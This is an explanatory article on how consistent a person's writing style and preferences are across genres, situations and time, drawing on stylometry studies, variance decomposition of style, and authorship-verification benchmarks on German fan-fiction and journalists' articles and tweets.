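# How stable individual writing preferences are across contexts and time

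## What writing style and writing preferences are, and how stability is measured

Writing style is the pattern of language habits across one person's texts, such as which small words they use most, how long their sentences are and where they put commas. Stylometry is the statistical measurement of such patterns, mostly to compare authors. One person might write an email to a manager, a review of a vacuum cleaner and a message to a friend on the same day. The email has a greeting and complete sentences, the review addresses strangers and focuses on faults, and the message has no capitals. A colleague might still recognise all three as the work of one person, perhaps by a "though" at the end of a sentence. Investigators trying to identify who wrote an anonymous text care about what stays the same across such texts and for how long, as do developers of AI assistants that draft text in a user's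 own style.

*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar real example, three texts by one user of a German fan-fiction site. In a forum post, the user recalls a caterpillar falling from the ceiling and signs off with the emoticon "xD". The user's story has no "xD" and describes the robot Megatron walking through dark corridors, in slow sentences full of imagery. In a review, the user opens with "Hi", addresses the reviewed story's author directly, and uses "xD" again.

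### Idiolect, register and genre

Linguists call one person's language habits an idiolect. Bernard Bloch, who introduced the term in 1948, defined it more narrowly than most people do now, as everything one speaker could say, at one time, in using a language "to interact with one other speaker". Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, says Bloch limited the definition to one time because a person's speech changes over a lifetime, and to one listener so that an idiolect would not contain more than one style. By this definition, the writer of the email, the review and the message already has several idiolects and will have others in ten years.

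The linguists Fries and Pike, contemporaries of Bloch, thought even Bloch's limits were too broad, objecting that a speaker may drop to a whisper or burst into tearful speech mid-sentence with the same listener. Philosophers have kept a looser version of these limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a theorist who treats individual languages as more basic than shared ones will want to tie an idiolect to a time, a social setting or an occasion.

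Authorship researchers tend to use "idiolect" for whatever marks a person across all of their texts, which makes Bloch's stipulation testable. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) converted some three million English texts by 40,000 authors into lists of numbers that describe style. They grouped each author's texts into one to seven clusters, choosing the number that best fitted texts they had set aside. One cluster was enough for 21% of the author models, 61% needed two to four, and the rest needed five or more. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that some clusters may reflect subject matter, but the result is closer to Bloch's several idiolects than to one style per person.

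Texts also differ in register and genre. A register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a formal letter or a chat message. A genre is a recognised kind of text, such as a review, a forum post or a story. The two overlap, but texts of the same genre can differ in register. A product review, for example, can be chatty or formal.

Grieve's study suggests that register and personal style affect many of the same words. Stylometrists most often count function words, the grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but" that reveal little about a text's topic. Grieve took 130 opinion columns each by William Hague and Charles Moore, two conservative writers of similar age and background who wrote for the same British newspaper. One analysis used the frequencies of 50 function words, and another used grammatical features that linguists use to distinguish registers. Both separated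 the two men's columns, and they ranked the 260 columns almost identically, with an absolute correlation of 0.90. Moore told more stories, which use "was", "he" and "her" more often, while Hague argued more, which led him to use more of "will", "to" and "be". Grieve concludes that stylometry works because authors write in slightly different registers even when their situation is the same. A comparison of two columnists cannot establish this for writers in general, and Grieve asks for more research. Still, the example shows that a measured habit can reflect what a writer tends to do, such as making a point through an anecdote, rather than a verbal tic.

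### Features and tests of authorship

A feature is anything a researcher can count in a text. Many features are n-grams, sequences of n adjacent characters, words or parts of speech. "Of the" is a word bigram, "tion" is a four-character sequence, and article–adjective–noun is a part-of-speech trigram. One program that Kiefer and colleagues tested uses more than 4,000 features: the 1,000 most common word bigrams, the 1,000 most common part-of-speech trigrams and the 2,500 most common four-character sequences, along with punctuation, emojis, word lengths and a few others. In newer methods, a neural network learns which features to use. It is trained to turn texts by the same author into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings.

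How a researcher counts also matters. Sociolinguists usually count a form against its alternatives, for instance the share of times a person writes "trunk" rather than "boot". Stylometrists count a form against all the words in the text. As Grieve points out, "the" and "of" have no obvious alternatives, so the first method cannot measure them. The second can, but its counts also depend on the text's purpose. For example, anyone who tells a story will use more past-tense verbs.

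Researchers test whether features of a text identify its writer by having a program use them to guess the author. In authorship verification, the program decides whether two texts have the same author. In authorship attribution, it chooses the author from a set of candidates. Yadav and colleagues used 40,000 candidates and counted an attempt as a success if the true author was among the program's eight most likely. Either task can go wrong through topic leakage, which means recognising an author by subject matter and mistaking it for style, as when a program matches two posts because both are about beekeeping. Using these methods to link an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a person or to another account is called deanonymization.

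Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a program identifies texts by the same author. Precision is the share of its "same author" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of texts, 50 of them by the same author. A program labels 40 pairs "same author", and 30 of those labels are correct. Its precision is 30/40 = 0.75, its recall is 30/50 = 0.60, and its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. A program that labeled every pair "same author" would have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would also be 0.67. But its accuracy, the share of all pairs labeled correctly, would be only 0.50, compared with 0.70 for the first program. On tests with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, such as those of Kiefer and colleagues, an F1 near 0.67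 is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the accuracy is also good.

### Habits and preferences

A writing sample shows a person's style habits, which are regularities in how they write, whether or not they want or notice them. A writing preference is how a person wants a given text to be written, including a text that an assistant writes for them. Someone may send long, tangled emails only because shortening them takes time, and would be glad if an assistant kept them short. Someone else may want wedding vows in a style they have never used. In both cases, copying the person's past writing would not produce what they want.

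Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) observed such a gap in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, an experiment with 81 participants. Each participant wrote some texts alone, on tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. For other tasks, a language model wrote a draft from details the participant supplied, and the participant edited it to sound like themselves. The researchers compared embeddings of the texts and found that editing moved the drafts towards the participant's unassisted writing but left them closer to the model's output. Participants nonetheless thought the edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written alone. They may not have noticed the remaining traces of the model, or they may have noticed and not minded. The stakes were also lower than in real life, because participants had made up the details to protect their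 privacy. Still, the experiment shows that people can approve of a text that differs from their measured habits.

Habits are still a reasonable first guess at preferences. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a writing tool that extracts a few traits, such as tone and sentence structure, from a short sample of the user's prose and fits its suggestions to them. This raised users' sense of owning the text by about 0.43 points and the share of the AI's text they used by about 5 percentage points. Other assistants use samples to infer a preference description, a written summary of the user's preferences, and then follow it.

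Preferences also depend on the reader. A participant in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of AI writing tools among Black users, tells the tool whether an email is for a friend or a professional, and what language to use for each. A single description of how this person likes to write would leave out that difference.

### Four parts of a measured habit

Psychologists have a standard method for separating what belongs to a person from what belongs to a situation. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (2016), a review article, sets it out with anxiety as the example, and it applies to writing without much change. The value of a feature in one text is the sum of the average over all people and situations and four further parts:

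value = overall average + person effect + situation effect + person-by-situation interaction + noise

The person effect is how far a writer's average across all situations lies above or below the average for all writers. The situation effect is how much a situation changes people's writing in general. For example, most people use more contractions with friends than with managers. The interaction is how a particular writer differs in a particular situation after accounting for both effects, as when someone writes formally everywhere except in reviews. Noise is chance variation from one text to the next.

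The invented figures below show how many contractions, such as "don't" and "it's", three writers use per 1,000 words. Suppose each figure averages enough texts to eliminate the noise.

| Writer | Work email | Product review | Message to a friend | Writer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 16 | 19 | 14 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Chloe | 2 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Situation's average | 5 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

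Ana's person effect is 14 − 10 = +4, and the situation effect of reviews is 9 − 10 = −1. If only these two effects mattered, she would use 10 + 4 − 1 = 13 contractions in her reviews. She uses 16, so the interaction is +3. In her emails, she would use 10 + 4 − 5 = 9, but she uses 7, so the interaction is −2.

Now suppose that only the emails exist. Ana's figure is 7 and the email average is 5, so she is 2 above average. That 2 is the sum of a person effect of +4 and an interaction of −2, but a person effect of +2 with no interaction, or an interaction of +2 with no person effect, would produce the same emails. We also can't tell that email pushes everyone 5 below their usual level, since there is no other situation to compare. A thousand more emails would reduce the noise but would not separate the other three parts. Using the emails to predict other writing can therefore lead to errors.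 If we assume that Ana is always 2 above average, we predict 11 contractions for her reviews, but she actually uses 16.

To separate the parts, a study has to observe the same people in the same several situations. It also needs more than one text by each writer in each situation, because with only one, an odd result could be either interaction or noise. Interactions can be large. The review article reports that in 22 samples of people who rated their anxiety in various situations, interactions accounted for 17% of the variance (a measure of spread), compared with 8% for person effects and 7% for situations. Those figures concern anxiety and do not carry over to prose, but they are a reason not to treat the interaction as a leftover.

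Studies of word use face the same limits. *Ambulatory assessment of language use* (Lazarević, Bjekić and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of collecting language from Serbian speakers. In one, 74 students wore a device that recorded short snippets of their talk over three days, at home, outdoors and in lectures. In the other, 250 people wrote down their stream of thought ten times over two months. The second method gave steadier measurements, but it involved only one situation. Lazarević and colleagues note that it therefore mostly measures stability over time, while the recordings mix stability over time with stability across situations. Some of the extra steadiness may come from the situation staying the same.

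### Absolute and rank-order stability

A feature has absolute stability if its value does not change, and rank-order stability if people keep their places relative to one another, even if the values change. Ana's contractions rise from 7 in emails to 19 in messages, so the feature lacks absolute stability. But Ana uses more than Ben, and Ben more than Chloe, in every column of the table, so the rank order is perfectly stable.

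The same distinction applies to drift, which is change over time in one person's style or preferences. If everyone on a forum writes shorter posts each year, the person with the longest posts may still write the longest ones. *Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders*, a review from clinical psychology, contrasts rank-order stability with mean-level stability, in which a group's average stays the same. Mean-level stability is weaker than absolute stability, because a group's average can stay the same while its members change rank.

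Rank-order stability is usually a correlation between people's ranks on two occasions, with 1 for an identical order and about 0 for no relation. The correlation can also compare ranks across situations. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, computes it for each pair of contexts and averages the results. The study also uses ipsative stability, which concerns the order of several traits within one individual. For Ana, it would measure whether she always uses more contractions than semicolons. An assistant with a single user has nobody to rank that user against, so it can compute only ipsative stability.

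Different measures of stability can lead to different conclusions about the same data. Lazarević and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yee and colleagues, which found almost no absolute stability in written messages. People kept their rank relative to one another to some extent in their use of words about psychological matters (rank-order stability of 0.35), but hardly at all in their use of grammatical categories (0.14).

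### A stability score

Kiefer and colleagues combine two spreads in one number for each feature:

stability = 1 − (within-author spread across genres) / (between-author spread + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means that each author barely changes from genre to genre while authors differ clearly from one another. A score of 0 means that the two spreads are equal, and a negative score means that authors vary more across genres than they differ from one another. Kiefer and colleagues found positive scores for most of their features, though which features scored highest depended on the genres.

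Use of the word "but" would be a stable feature if Ana used it 3, 4 and 5 times per 1,000 words in her emails, reviews and messages, Ben used it 9, 8 and 7 times, and Chloe used it 12, 11 and 13 times. The within-author spread, taken as the average of the writers' own standard deviations, is 0.82. The writers' averages are 4, 8 and 12, with a standard deviation of 3.27, so the score is 1 − 0.82/3.27 = 0.75.

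Contractions, from the table above, are unstable by this measure. The writers' averages are 14, 10 and 6, so the between-author spread is again 3.27. But each writer varies a lot between situations, with an average standard deviation of 4.80, so the score is 1 − 4.80/3.27 = −0.47.

This same feature kept a perfect rank order. Its score is low mostly because the situation effect moves all three writers together, which inflates the spread within each of them. Subtracting each situation's average before the calculation reduces the within-author spread to 1.46 and raises the score to 0.55. A feature with a low score may therefore still help to recognise someone, provided one knows what is normal for the genre. The score also depends on which writers are compared. Adding writers whose habits differ more from one another raises the between-author spread, and with it the score, even though no one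 has become more consistent.

The score is high for features that are both stable and distinctive, which are the features needed to identify an author. It can be misleading for personalization, the fitting of an assistant's text to its user, which requires features that are stable and wanted. Suppose that nearly everyone on a team opens emails with the recipient's name and wants an assistant to do the same. The between-author spread is then close to zero, and a few lapses by each writer are enough to make the score strongly negative. The greeting does not help identify who wrote an email, but an assistant that left it out would annoy the team. Conversely, a misspelling that one member makes in every kind of text could help identify that person, who would probably want an assistant to correct it.

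## How much style depends on the writer and how much on the situation

Hardly any collections of texts outside experiments can separate the writer's influence on style from the situation's. Few people leave behind a complaint, an apology and a job application, and those who do wrote them for different reasons and at different times. A Czech team therefore asked 200 people to write the texts it needed.

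### Four letters by 200 writers

*Register versus idiolect variation*, a set of slides by Cvrček, Komrsková and colleagues (2018), presents preliminary results from a study of letters written in different situations. The team chose native speakers of Czech whose mix of ages, genders and levels of education matched the population's. Each person wrote four letters of 180 to 200 words within one day. Two were formal (a complaint and a cover letter) and two were informal (an apology and a letter from a holiday). The complaint and the holiday letter put the writer in a dominant position, and the cover letter and the apology put the writer in a submissive one.

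They measured the letters with a multidimensional model of Czech. To build such a model, researchers count many features in a large and varied collection of texts and look for features whose frequencies vary together. Each group of these features forms a dimension, and every text gets a score on each dimension. Marklová, Buchmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Register in Czech*, describe the Czech model as having eight dimensions based on 122 features. The first runs from static to dynamic and the second from prepared to spontaneous. Each letter is a point in a space with eight axes, and two letters are similar in style if their points are close together. The invented letters were close to comparable texts written outside the experiment, which suggests the participants took the tasks seriously.

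Cvrček and colleagues estimated the influence of situation and author with three statistical methods, giving more weight to the more important dimensions:

| Method | Situation's share | Author's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of variance | 61% | 39% | 1.6 |
| Kruskal–Wallis test (uses ranks) | 63% | 37% | 1.7 |
| Mixed-effects model | 73% | 27% | 2.7 |

In the final analysis, which the team published in 2020, the situation explained about 1.5 times as much variation overall as the author.

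The shares in each row add up to 100%, so they cover only the variation that situation and author together explain. If the situation explained 30% of all variation and the author 20%, the table would show 60% and 40%. It would leave out the other 50%, which comes from noise and from differences in how individual writers react to particular situations. The team could not have separated these two sources because it had only one letter per person in each situation.

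The slides also report that, on average, two letters by the same author were 1.46 units apart, while two letters written for the same task were 1.10 apart. So a person's complaint was typically more like a stranger's complaint than like their own apology. These distances show that the situation matters more than the author, but not how much the author matters. Even if all 200 writers had been interchangeable, their complaints would have differed somewhat by chance. The distance between letters that share neither author nor task would be a better baseline for judging the author's influence.

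Two features of the design probably lowered the situation's share and raised the person's. All the texts were letters of about the same length, so the situations differed less than an email and a story do. Each person also wrote all four letters on one day. Someone who was tired that day may have used shorter sentences throughout, and the analysis would attribute those to the person.

The writer's influence on style also depends on the kind of text. Holiday letters varied more than the other three kinds, and Cvrček and colleagues conclude that rigid, highly conventional types of text leave less room for individual variation. If they are right, ten cover letters reveal less about a person's style than ten holiday letters.

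### Seven registers by 112 students

Across a wider range of situations, the author accounts for almost none of the variation in style. *Linguistic Variation Across Texts* (Gracheva, 2023) analysed 736 texts by 112 students at Aston University in Britain, in seven registers: essays, emails, text messages, business memos, evaluations of the campus, spoken descriptions of pictures, and interviews about food. The students had written the essays, emails and messages for their own purposes, and produced the rest at the researchers' request. The analysis used one text per student in each register, except for the evaluations, which only 64 students had supplied.

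Gracheva built a new model from these texts, starting with 81 features. It has four dimensions, and on each of them she estimated how much of the variation in scores the register and the author explained:

| Dimension | Register | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-like elaboration or dense information | 76% | 1% |
| Abstract or concrete | 79.4% | 0.3% |
| Describing others, or talking about oneself and to the reader | 77% | 0.5% |
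| Stance (wording such as "I think that" or "she said that") | 38.3% | 0.5% |

Unlike the Czech figures, these are shares of all the variation, but that does not explain the gap. Rescaled in the Czech way, the author's share on the first dimension is still only 1/(76 + 1), or 1.3%, compared with 27% to 39% in the letters. A likelier reason is that an interview and a text message differ far more than two letters do. Gracheva attributes the large effect of register to the extreme differences between the seven registers. The writers were also more alike, since they were all students at one university and nearly all were aged 19 to 23, while the Czech sample ranged from teenagers to people over 55. More varied situations and more similar writers both shrink the author's share, so there is no single figure for how much of style is personal.

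The method of measurement also affects the result. A multidimensional model picks out features that vary together across a collection of texts, and in a collection of seven very different registers, those will mostly be features that distinguish registers. Gracheva's four dimensions capture 21% of the variation in the features she counted. A writer could favor "though" or misspell "definitely" in every text without noticeably changing any of the four scores.

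Small differences can also add up, so an author can be recognisable even when authorship explains almost none of the variation in any one measure. Suppose two writers differ by only 0.1 standard deviations on each of 1,000 unrelated features. Their texts are nearly indistinguishable on any one feature, but a program that combines all 1,000 in the best way can separate them by 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2 standard deviations, which is enough to tell most of their texts apart. The gain is smaller in practice because real features overlap.

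On the stance dimension, register and author together leave about 61% of the variation unexplained. Some of this may come from differences in situation within a register. Gracheva read the emails with the most extreme scores and found that those rich in stance were mostly about personal matters, such as a missed deadline or a lost work placement, while those with little stance mostly concerned coursework content or official business. Because all of them count as emails, the variation attributed to register does not include these differences.

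### Individual writers across registers

Gracheva then looked at where each student's texts stood relative to the average for their register. Some students kept a consistent tendency in most registers, for instance by packing in more information than their peers. Most did not. One student, Author 26, had the following scores for stance:

| Register | Author 26 | Register's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
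| Essay | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Business memo | −0.65 | −0.85 | +0.20 |
| Campus evaluation | 0.26 | −0.28 | +0.54 |
| Interview | −0.99 | −0.59 | −0.40 |
| Email | 1.15 | 0.39 | +0.76 |
| Picture description | 1.46 | 0.28 | +1.18 |

The differences average +0.38, so this student expresses somewhat more stance than others overall. But the differences for the picture description and the interview have opposite signs, so one would not predict even the direction of the other. Another student, Author 59, used little stance in most registers but a lot in a picture description. The task did not require this, since other students only described what they saw. Gracheva suggests that, apart from a register's conventions and their own general preferences, people also follow their own ideas of what is appropriate or effective in that register.

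If so, these are interactions between person and situation, and they would matter for predicting a writer's next text. But noise could explain any one of them equally well. Author 26's email was about losing a work placement, the kind of topic that raised stance in other students' emails. Without a second and third email from the same student, nobody can tell whether their emails usually score high or only this one did.

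The dissertation summarises a separate study in which Gracheva found more consistency. She compared the memoirs, speeches and official correspondence of four US presidents, Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. Register again affected more features than the individual did, and more strongly. However, the presidents also differed from one another in consistent ways across the three registers. Bush, for example, relied more on nouns than the others in all three. Each president still changed style between registers in the expected way. The presidents therefore had some rank-order stability but not absolute stability. This stability may not be entirely their own, because staff and co-writers often help to draft presidential texts. Four people are also too few to show how common such consistency is.

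### Consistency within one kind of writing

Psychologists have often described word use as a stable trait, which seems to conflict with an author's share of 1%. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. In 1999, Pennebaker and King tested the consistency of word use in daily diaries by 15 inpatients in treatment for addiction, daily class assignments by 35 students, and published abstracts by 40 prominent social psychologists. A program counted the words in each text that belonged to categories such as pronouns or negative emotions. More than 36 of these categories had good internal consistency.

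Internal consistency is a form of rank-order stability. It is high if people who use many emotion words in some of their texts also tend to use many in the rest. But each group in this study produced only one kind of text. The results show that a diarist's style stays recognisable across diary entries, but not whether the same person's letters would share that style.

The usual measure of internal consistency, Cronbach's alpha, also describes a collection of texts rather than a single one. If there are k texts per person and the average correlation between any two of them is r, then (for standardised scores)

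alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If single texts correlate at a weak 0.15, alpha is 0.26 with two texts per person, 0.64 with ten and 0.78 with twenty, which most psychologists would call good. Alpha rises only because averaging removes noise, so twenty texts give a dependable picture of someone's usual level even though each text says little on its own. Mehl, Robbins and Holleran, in *How Taking a Word for a Word Can Be Problematic* (2012), point out that Pennebaker and King's correlations for single texts were about as low as those they themselves found between very different situations.

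### Conversation and private writing

Those situations were everyday conversation and private writing. Mehl and colleagues had 90 students carry a device that recorded 30-second snippets of their talk on two weekdays, about an hour of sound per person. Afterwards, each student sat alone in a cubicle for 20 minutes and typed whatever came to mind. The correlation between the two sources was 0.16 for positive emotion words, 0.18 for negative ones and 0.08 for verbal immediacy. Immediacy is a combined measure of how personal and involved language is, and it is higher when people use "I" and the present tense often and use few articles or long words. With 90 people, even the highest of these correlations is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.37.

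The link between word use and personality also changed with the situation. Students who described themselves as extraverted used more immediate language in conversation (a correlation of 0.24) but not in their private writing (−0.06). Neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and easily upset, was linked to immediate language in private writing (0.24) but not in conversation (0.00). More neurotic students also used more negative emotion words when writing alone (0.27), but hardly more when talking to others (0.06). Mehl and colleagues had predicted this because they expected a trait to show most in situations relevant to it. Extraversion concerns how people behave in company, while neuroticism largely concerns private thoughts and feelings.

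A few links between word use and personality held in both settings. Students who swore more described themselves as less agreeable, and those who used more anger words described themselves as less conscientious. In general, though, a program trained to infer personality from diaries would get it wrong in conversations. For example, it would rate people who often said "I" as anxious when they were merely sociable.

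It is unclear whether the correlations were low mainly because the students spoke in one setting and typed in the other, or because they were in company in one and alone in the other. *Assessing the Level of Stability of Idiolectal Features* (2018), a pilot study, examined changes of mode (speech or writing), topic and time, and found that changing mode altered the texts most. The relative frequencies of certain discourse markers, words such as "well" or "anyway" that organise what someone is saying, stayed fairly stable in every comparison, though a pilot study is thin evidence for any particular marker. If mode does matter more than topic and time, the students' low correlations are better evidence of how talking differs from typing than of how, for example, an email differs from a review. Two kinds of writing by the same person should usually have more in common than that person's speech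 and writing.

### Three explanations of individual style

A traditional explanation for why one person's texts resemble one another is that writers choose function words unconsciously and so cannot help leaving traces. Grieve finds this unconvincing because columnists reread and edit their articles, function words included, and because an unconscious habit need not be unique to one person. Linguists have proposed explanations that go further, and these lead to different expectations about what happens when a writer changes genre.

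The forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard treats individual style as a personal dialect. Dialects differ between countries, regions, cities and even neighbourhoods. Since no two people have the same background, the argument goes, the differences should continue down to the individual. The evidence comes from choices between forms that mean the same thing. In one criminal case, Coulthard examined text messages from a teenager's phone that her adult lover was suspected of sending. He looked at choices such as "to u" or "2u" and "isn't" or "aint", and found the messages more consistent with the lover's style.

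Because such alternatives have the same meaning, a change of purpose gives a writer little reason to switch between them. A personal dialect should therefore stay the same when the writer moves from telling a story to making an argument. It may still change with formality, as someone who texts "aint" may well write "isn't" in a job application. The theory's main weakness is that it covers only choices between equivalents, so it does not explain why people differ in their use of "the" and "of", which have no equivalents.

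Grieve's own explanation is the personal register, the idea that writers have different aims even in the same situation and their grammar differs as a result. If so, a writer's function word counts should change when the writer's aims change. As an example, Grieve cites his earlier work with Isobelle Clarke on Donald Trump's Twitter account, whose style Trump and his team adjusted as the 2016 campaign developed.

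A third approach starts from how the mind handles language. Nini (2023), in *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, objects that authorship research has become a branch of computer science with very little linguistics or cognitive science in it. His theory builds on cognitive linguistics, which holds that grammar grows out of use and explains it through general mental processes such as memory. Sequences that a person often hears and produces become stored units, and no two people have heard and produced the same ones. Nini turns these ideas into a mathematical framework and applies it in three computational experiments. Some of this work uses likelihood ratios, which express how much more probable the evidence is if one person wrote both texts than if two people did.

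On a view like this, a stored phrase should turn up wherever the writer has a use for it, and the stock of phrases should reflect what the person writes most. Some phrases from a lawyer's contracts might appear in her personal letters, but others would appear only in contracts because she has no use for them in a letter. The theory therefore allows for both stability and change, and data are needed to show how much there is of each.

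The three explanations can be true together. Grieve does not deny that personal dialects exist, only that they are the main reason standard stylometry works. Dialect and register may also have a common origin. Gracheva describes a proposal by Edward Finegan and Douglas Biber that social groups differ in their language partly because they have different access to registers. On their account, people who often deal with formal documents come to use more of the features of those documents. The same could apply to individuals. William Hague spent 26 years in Parliament before he wrote the columns that Grieve studied, and Charles Moore had a career in journalism. The apparent personal registers in their columns may come partly from the registers they had practised longest.

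### What two columnists can show

Grieve's evidence comes from comparing Moore's more narrative columns with Hague's more argumentative ones. The analysis of function words put 94.6% of Hague's columns and 91.5% of Moore's on opposite sides of a dividing line. The analysis of grammatical features separated them slightly better, with 96.2% of Hague's and 94.6% of Moore's. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.90, so Grieve concludes that both analyses found the same underlying pattern.

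Some of that agreement was unavoidable. Any two measures that separate the same two writers this well will correlate, even if they have nothing else in common. For bell-shaped distributions with about these success rates, the gap between the writers would by itself produce a correlation of roughly 0.7. A correlation of 0.90 therefore implies that the measures also agree to a good extent about columns by the same man. For both Moore and Hague, the two measures would tend to pick out the same columns as the most story-like. The two sets of features overlap, since "was" is a past-tense verb and "he" a third-person pronoun, but this supports Grieve's point more than it undermines it. Counts of function words partly measure how much storytelling a text contains, and the amount varies even within one author's columns.

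The case for extending this finding from these two men to writers in general is much weaker. Any two people differ in something, and a comparison of only two can't show whether their difference is typical of what separates authors. Two columnists who told equally many stories might differ mainly in dialect. Even Moore and Hague may differ in dialect to some extent. Moore used "which" as a relative pronoun 66 times and Hague 9 times, and Grieve accepts that this may be a matter of dialect. This kind of habit would probably appear in Moore's letters as well.

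Subject matter is another possible cause. In the passages that Grieve quotes, Moore discusses how church figures handled an abuse scandal and recalls a dinner in Paris, while Hague considers the government's prospects and future migration to Europe. Writers use "was" to describe past events and "will" to make forecasts, so if the two had swapped topics for a year, part of the difference between them might have reversed. A columnist's choice of topics is arguably part of his style, since he is free to choose them, but it would not help anyone recognise Moore in a text on a set topic.

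The study covers a single genre, so it cannot directly show whether style is stable across genres. Moore may tell stories in everything he writes, or he may tell them only in columns and write letters in a style as dry as Hague's. The 130 columns fit both possibilities equally well, just as the data in the invented example of Ana's emails fit both a general habit and one peculiar to emails. Grieve makes his claim about authors who write "in a given communicative context", and names register variation in individual authors' writing as a subject for further research.

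A proper test would compare the same writers across several genres, preferably on set topics. If the writers who narrate most in their columns also narrate most in their letters and reports, personal registers carry over. If the order changes from genre to genre, they do not, and an investigator should compare columns only with columns. Choices between equivalents, such as "which" and "that", should be more consistent across genres than counts of "was" and "he" if Coulthard's explanation applies to them. The Aston students' texts come closest to such a test, and most of the students ranked differently from one register to the next. But each student had only one text per register, often a short one, so noise could have hidden a modest personal tendency. The presidents did keep some of their differences, which suggests that at least some writers have such tendencies.

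## Which features survive a change of genre or topic

Kiefer and colleagues collected forum posts, reviews and stories by thousands of users of the German fan-fiction site described earlier, far more material than the Aston study had. They used it to build AVShift, a benchmark (a standard test) for authorship verification with more than 150,000 pairs of texts. If a program can still match one person's texts when one is a review and the other a story, something about the writer has survived the change of genre, though it may only be a favorite subject rather than style.

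### How a verifier compares two texts

Programs for authorship verification are called verifiers, and the oldest kind counts features. The verifier of this kind that did best on AVShift uses the more than 4,000 features mentioned earlier, such as the frequency of "aber in" ("but in"), and subtracts one text's values from the other's. Two texts by one person should produce many small differences, but some differences matter more than others. A method called XGBoost learns which differences matter most from pairs of texts whose authors are known. It builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For example, one tree might raise the estimated chance of a match if the texts differ by two or fewer exclamation marks per 1,000 words.

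A newer approach is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The strongest embedding model in the study, MSR, was trained on texts in 36 languages, but not German. It converts each of the two texts separately. The verifier then computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. If the similarity is above a threshold, the verifier reports that the same person wrote both texts. Kiefer and colleagues left the network unchanged and used the German pairs only to set the threshold.

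The third kind of verifier is a language model, Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters. The prompt contains both texts and the question of whether the same person wrote them. Fine-tuning on pairs with known answers then adjusts a small set of added weights until the model answers correctly more often. Because the model processes both texts together, it can in principle allow for their genres, which a single similarity threshold can't do. For instance, it could give no weight to the absence of "xD" from a story.

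### Reviews, stories and forum posts by the same people

In the genre part of AVShift, half of the text pairs have the same author and half have different authors. No author appears in both the training and the test data, so a verifier can't succeed by memorising individuals. The researchers removed usernames and sign-offs and took at most five matching and five non-matching pairs from any one author. To limit topic leakage, they required two stories by the same person to come from different works, two reviews to concern different stories, and two forum posts to come from different threads. Some leakage is still possible, because someone who writes three separate works about Megatron can supply a pair that a program could match by the robot's name.

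The fine-tuned Gemma model beat the other two kinds of verifier on every type of pair. Its best F1 was 0.89 for pairs of reviews, 0.80 for pairs of stories and 0.78 for pairs of forum posts. When trained on stories or forum posts instead of reviews, it scored only about 0.69 on reviews, barely above the 0.67 for calling every pair a match. Much of what it learned about telling storytellers apart evidently did little to help it tell reviewers apart. Forum posts were an exception, since training on reviews or stories worked better than training on forum posts, even for pairs of forum posts.

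Training on a mixture of all the pair types helped a great deal. The mixed model did best on forum posts and on all three combinations of genres, beating even models trained on the combination being tested. It reached an F1 of 0.77 when a review was paired with a forum post, almost as high as for two forum posts. Pairs that included one story were harder. Earlier studies had consistently reported large losses in performance when the two texts differ in genre, and Kiefer and colleagues conclude that varied training data can prevent much of this. A plausible reason is that a model trained on many people's writing across genres learns how a change of genre affects writers in general.

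Text length complicates these comparisons, because longer texts are easier to attribute. The average story in the data has 1,358 words, the average review 184 and the average forum post 173. The researchers therefore made a second version of the data with the same number of pairs in every set. They cut long texts and joined short ones by the same author so that every text had 500 words. Reviews were still the easiest to attribute, at 0.86, while stories and forum posts both scored 0.74, so neither length nor the amount of training data explains the difference. Joining short texts doesn't explain it either, since most forum posts also had to be joined. Reviewers may have firmer routines, such as how they open and the order in which they praise and criticise. They may also keep reviewing stories about the same characters, in which case topic would explain part of the difference.

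For pairs from different genres, F1 in the 500-word version fell to 0.67 or 0.68, about what a program would get by calling everything a match. Mixed training no longer helped, and Gemma was no longer clearly ahead of the other verifiers. Kiefer and colleagues mainly attribute this to the smaller training sets, which had 3,640 pairs, compared with 30,000 in the original mixture. The results for pairs of reviews and forum posts support this explanation. Those texts were almost three times as long as before, which should have made the task easier, but F1 still dropped from 0.77. A verifier seems to need many examples before it can recognize the same writer in different genres.

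### Journalists' articles and tweets

English data show a similar pattern. *CROSSNEWS* (Ma, Le and colleagues, 2025) links news articles to tweets by the same journalists. Its test set contains 100 articles and 100 tweets by each of 500 journalists at the New York Times, the Guardian and the Times of India. An n-gram verifier trained on pairs of articles was right about 69.5% of article pairs but only 52.4% of article-tweet pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The features it relied on, which included the word "said" and the colon, help explain the drop. A version trained on tweets gave most weight to the symbol "#". Such features can distinguish writers within a genre but are of little use for comparing a tweet with an article.

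Attribution accuracy also fell when the genre changed. The n-gram method picked the right journalist out of 500 in 61.4% of cases when the known and unknown texts were all articles, but in 8.1% when the unknown text was a tweet. The lower figure is still about 40 times the rate expected by chance, so some features of an author's writing carried over from articles to tweets.

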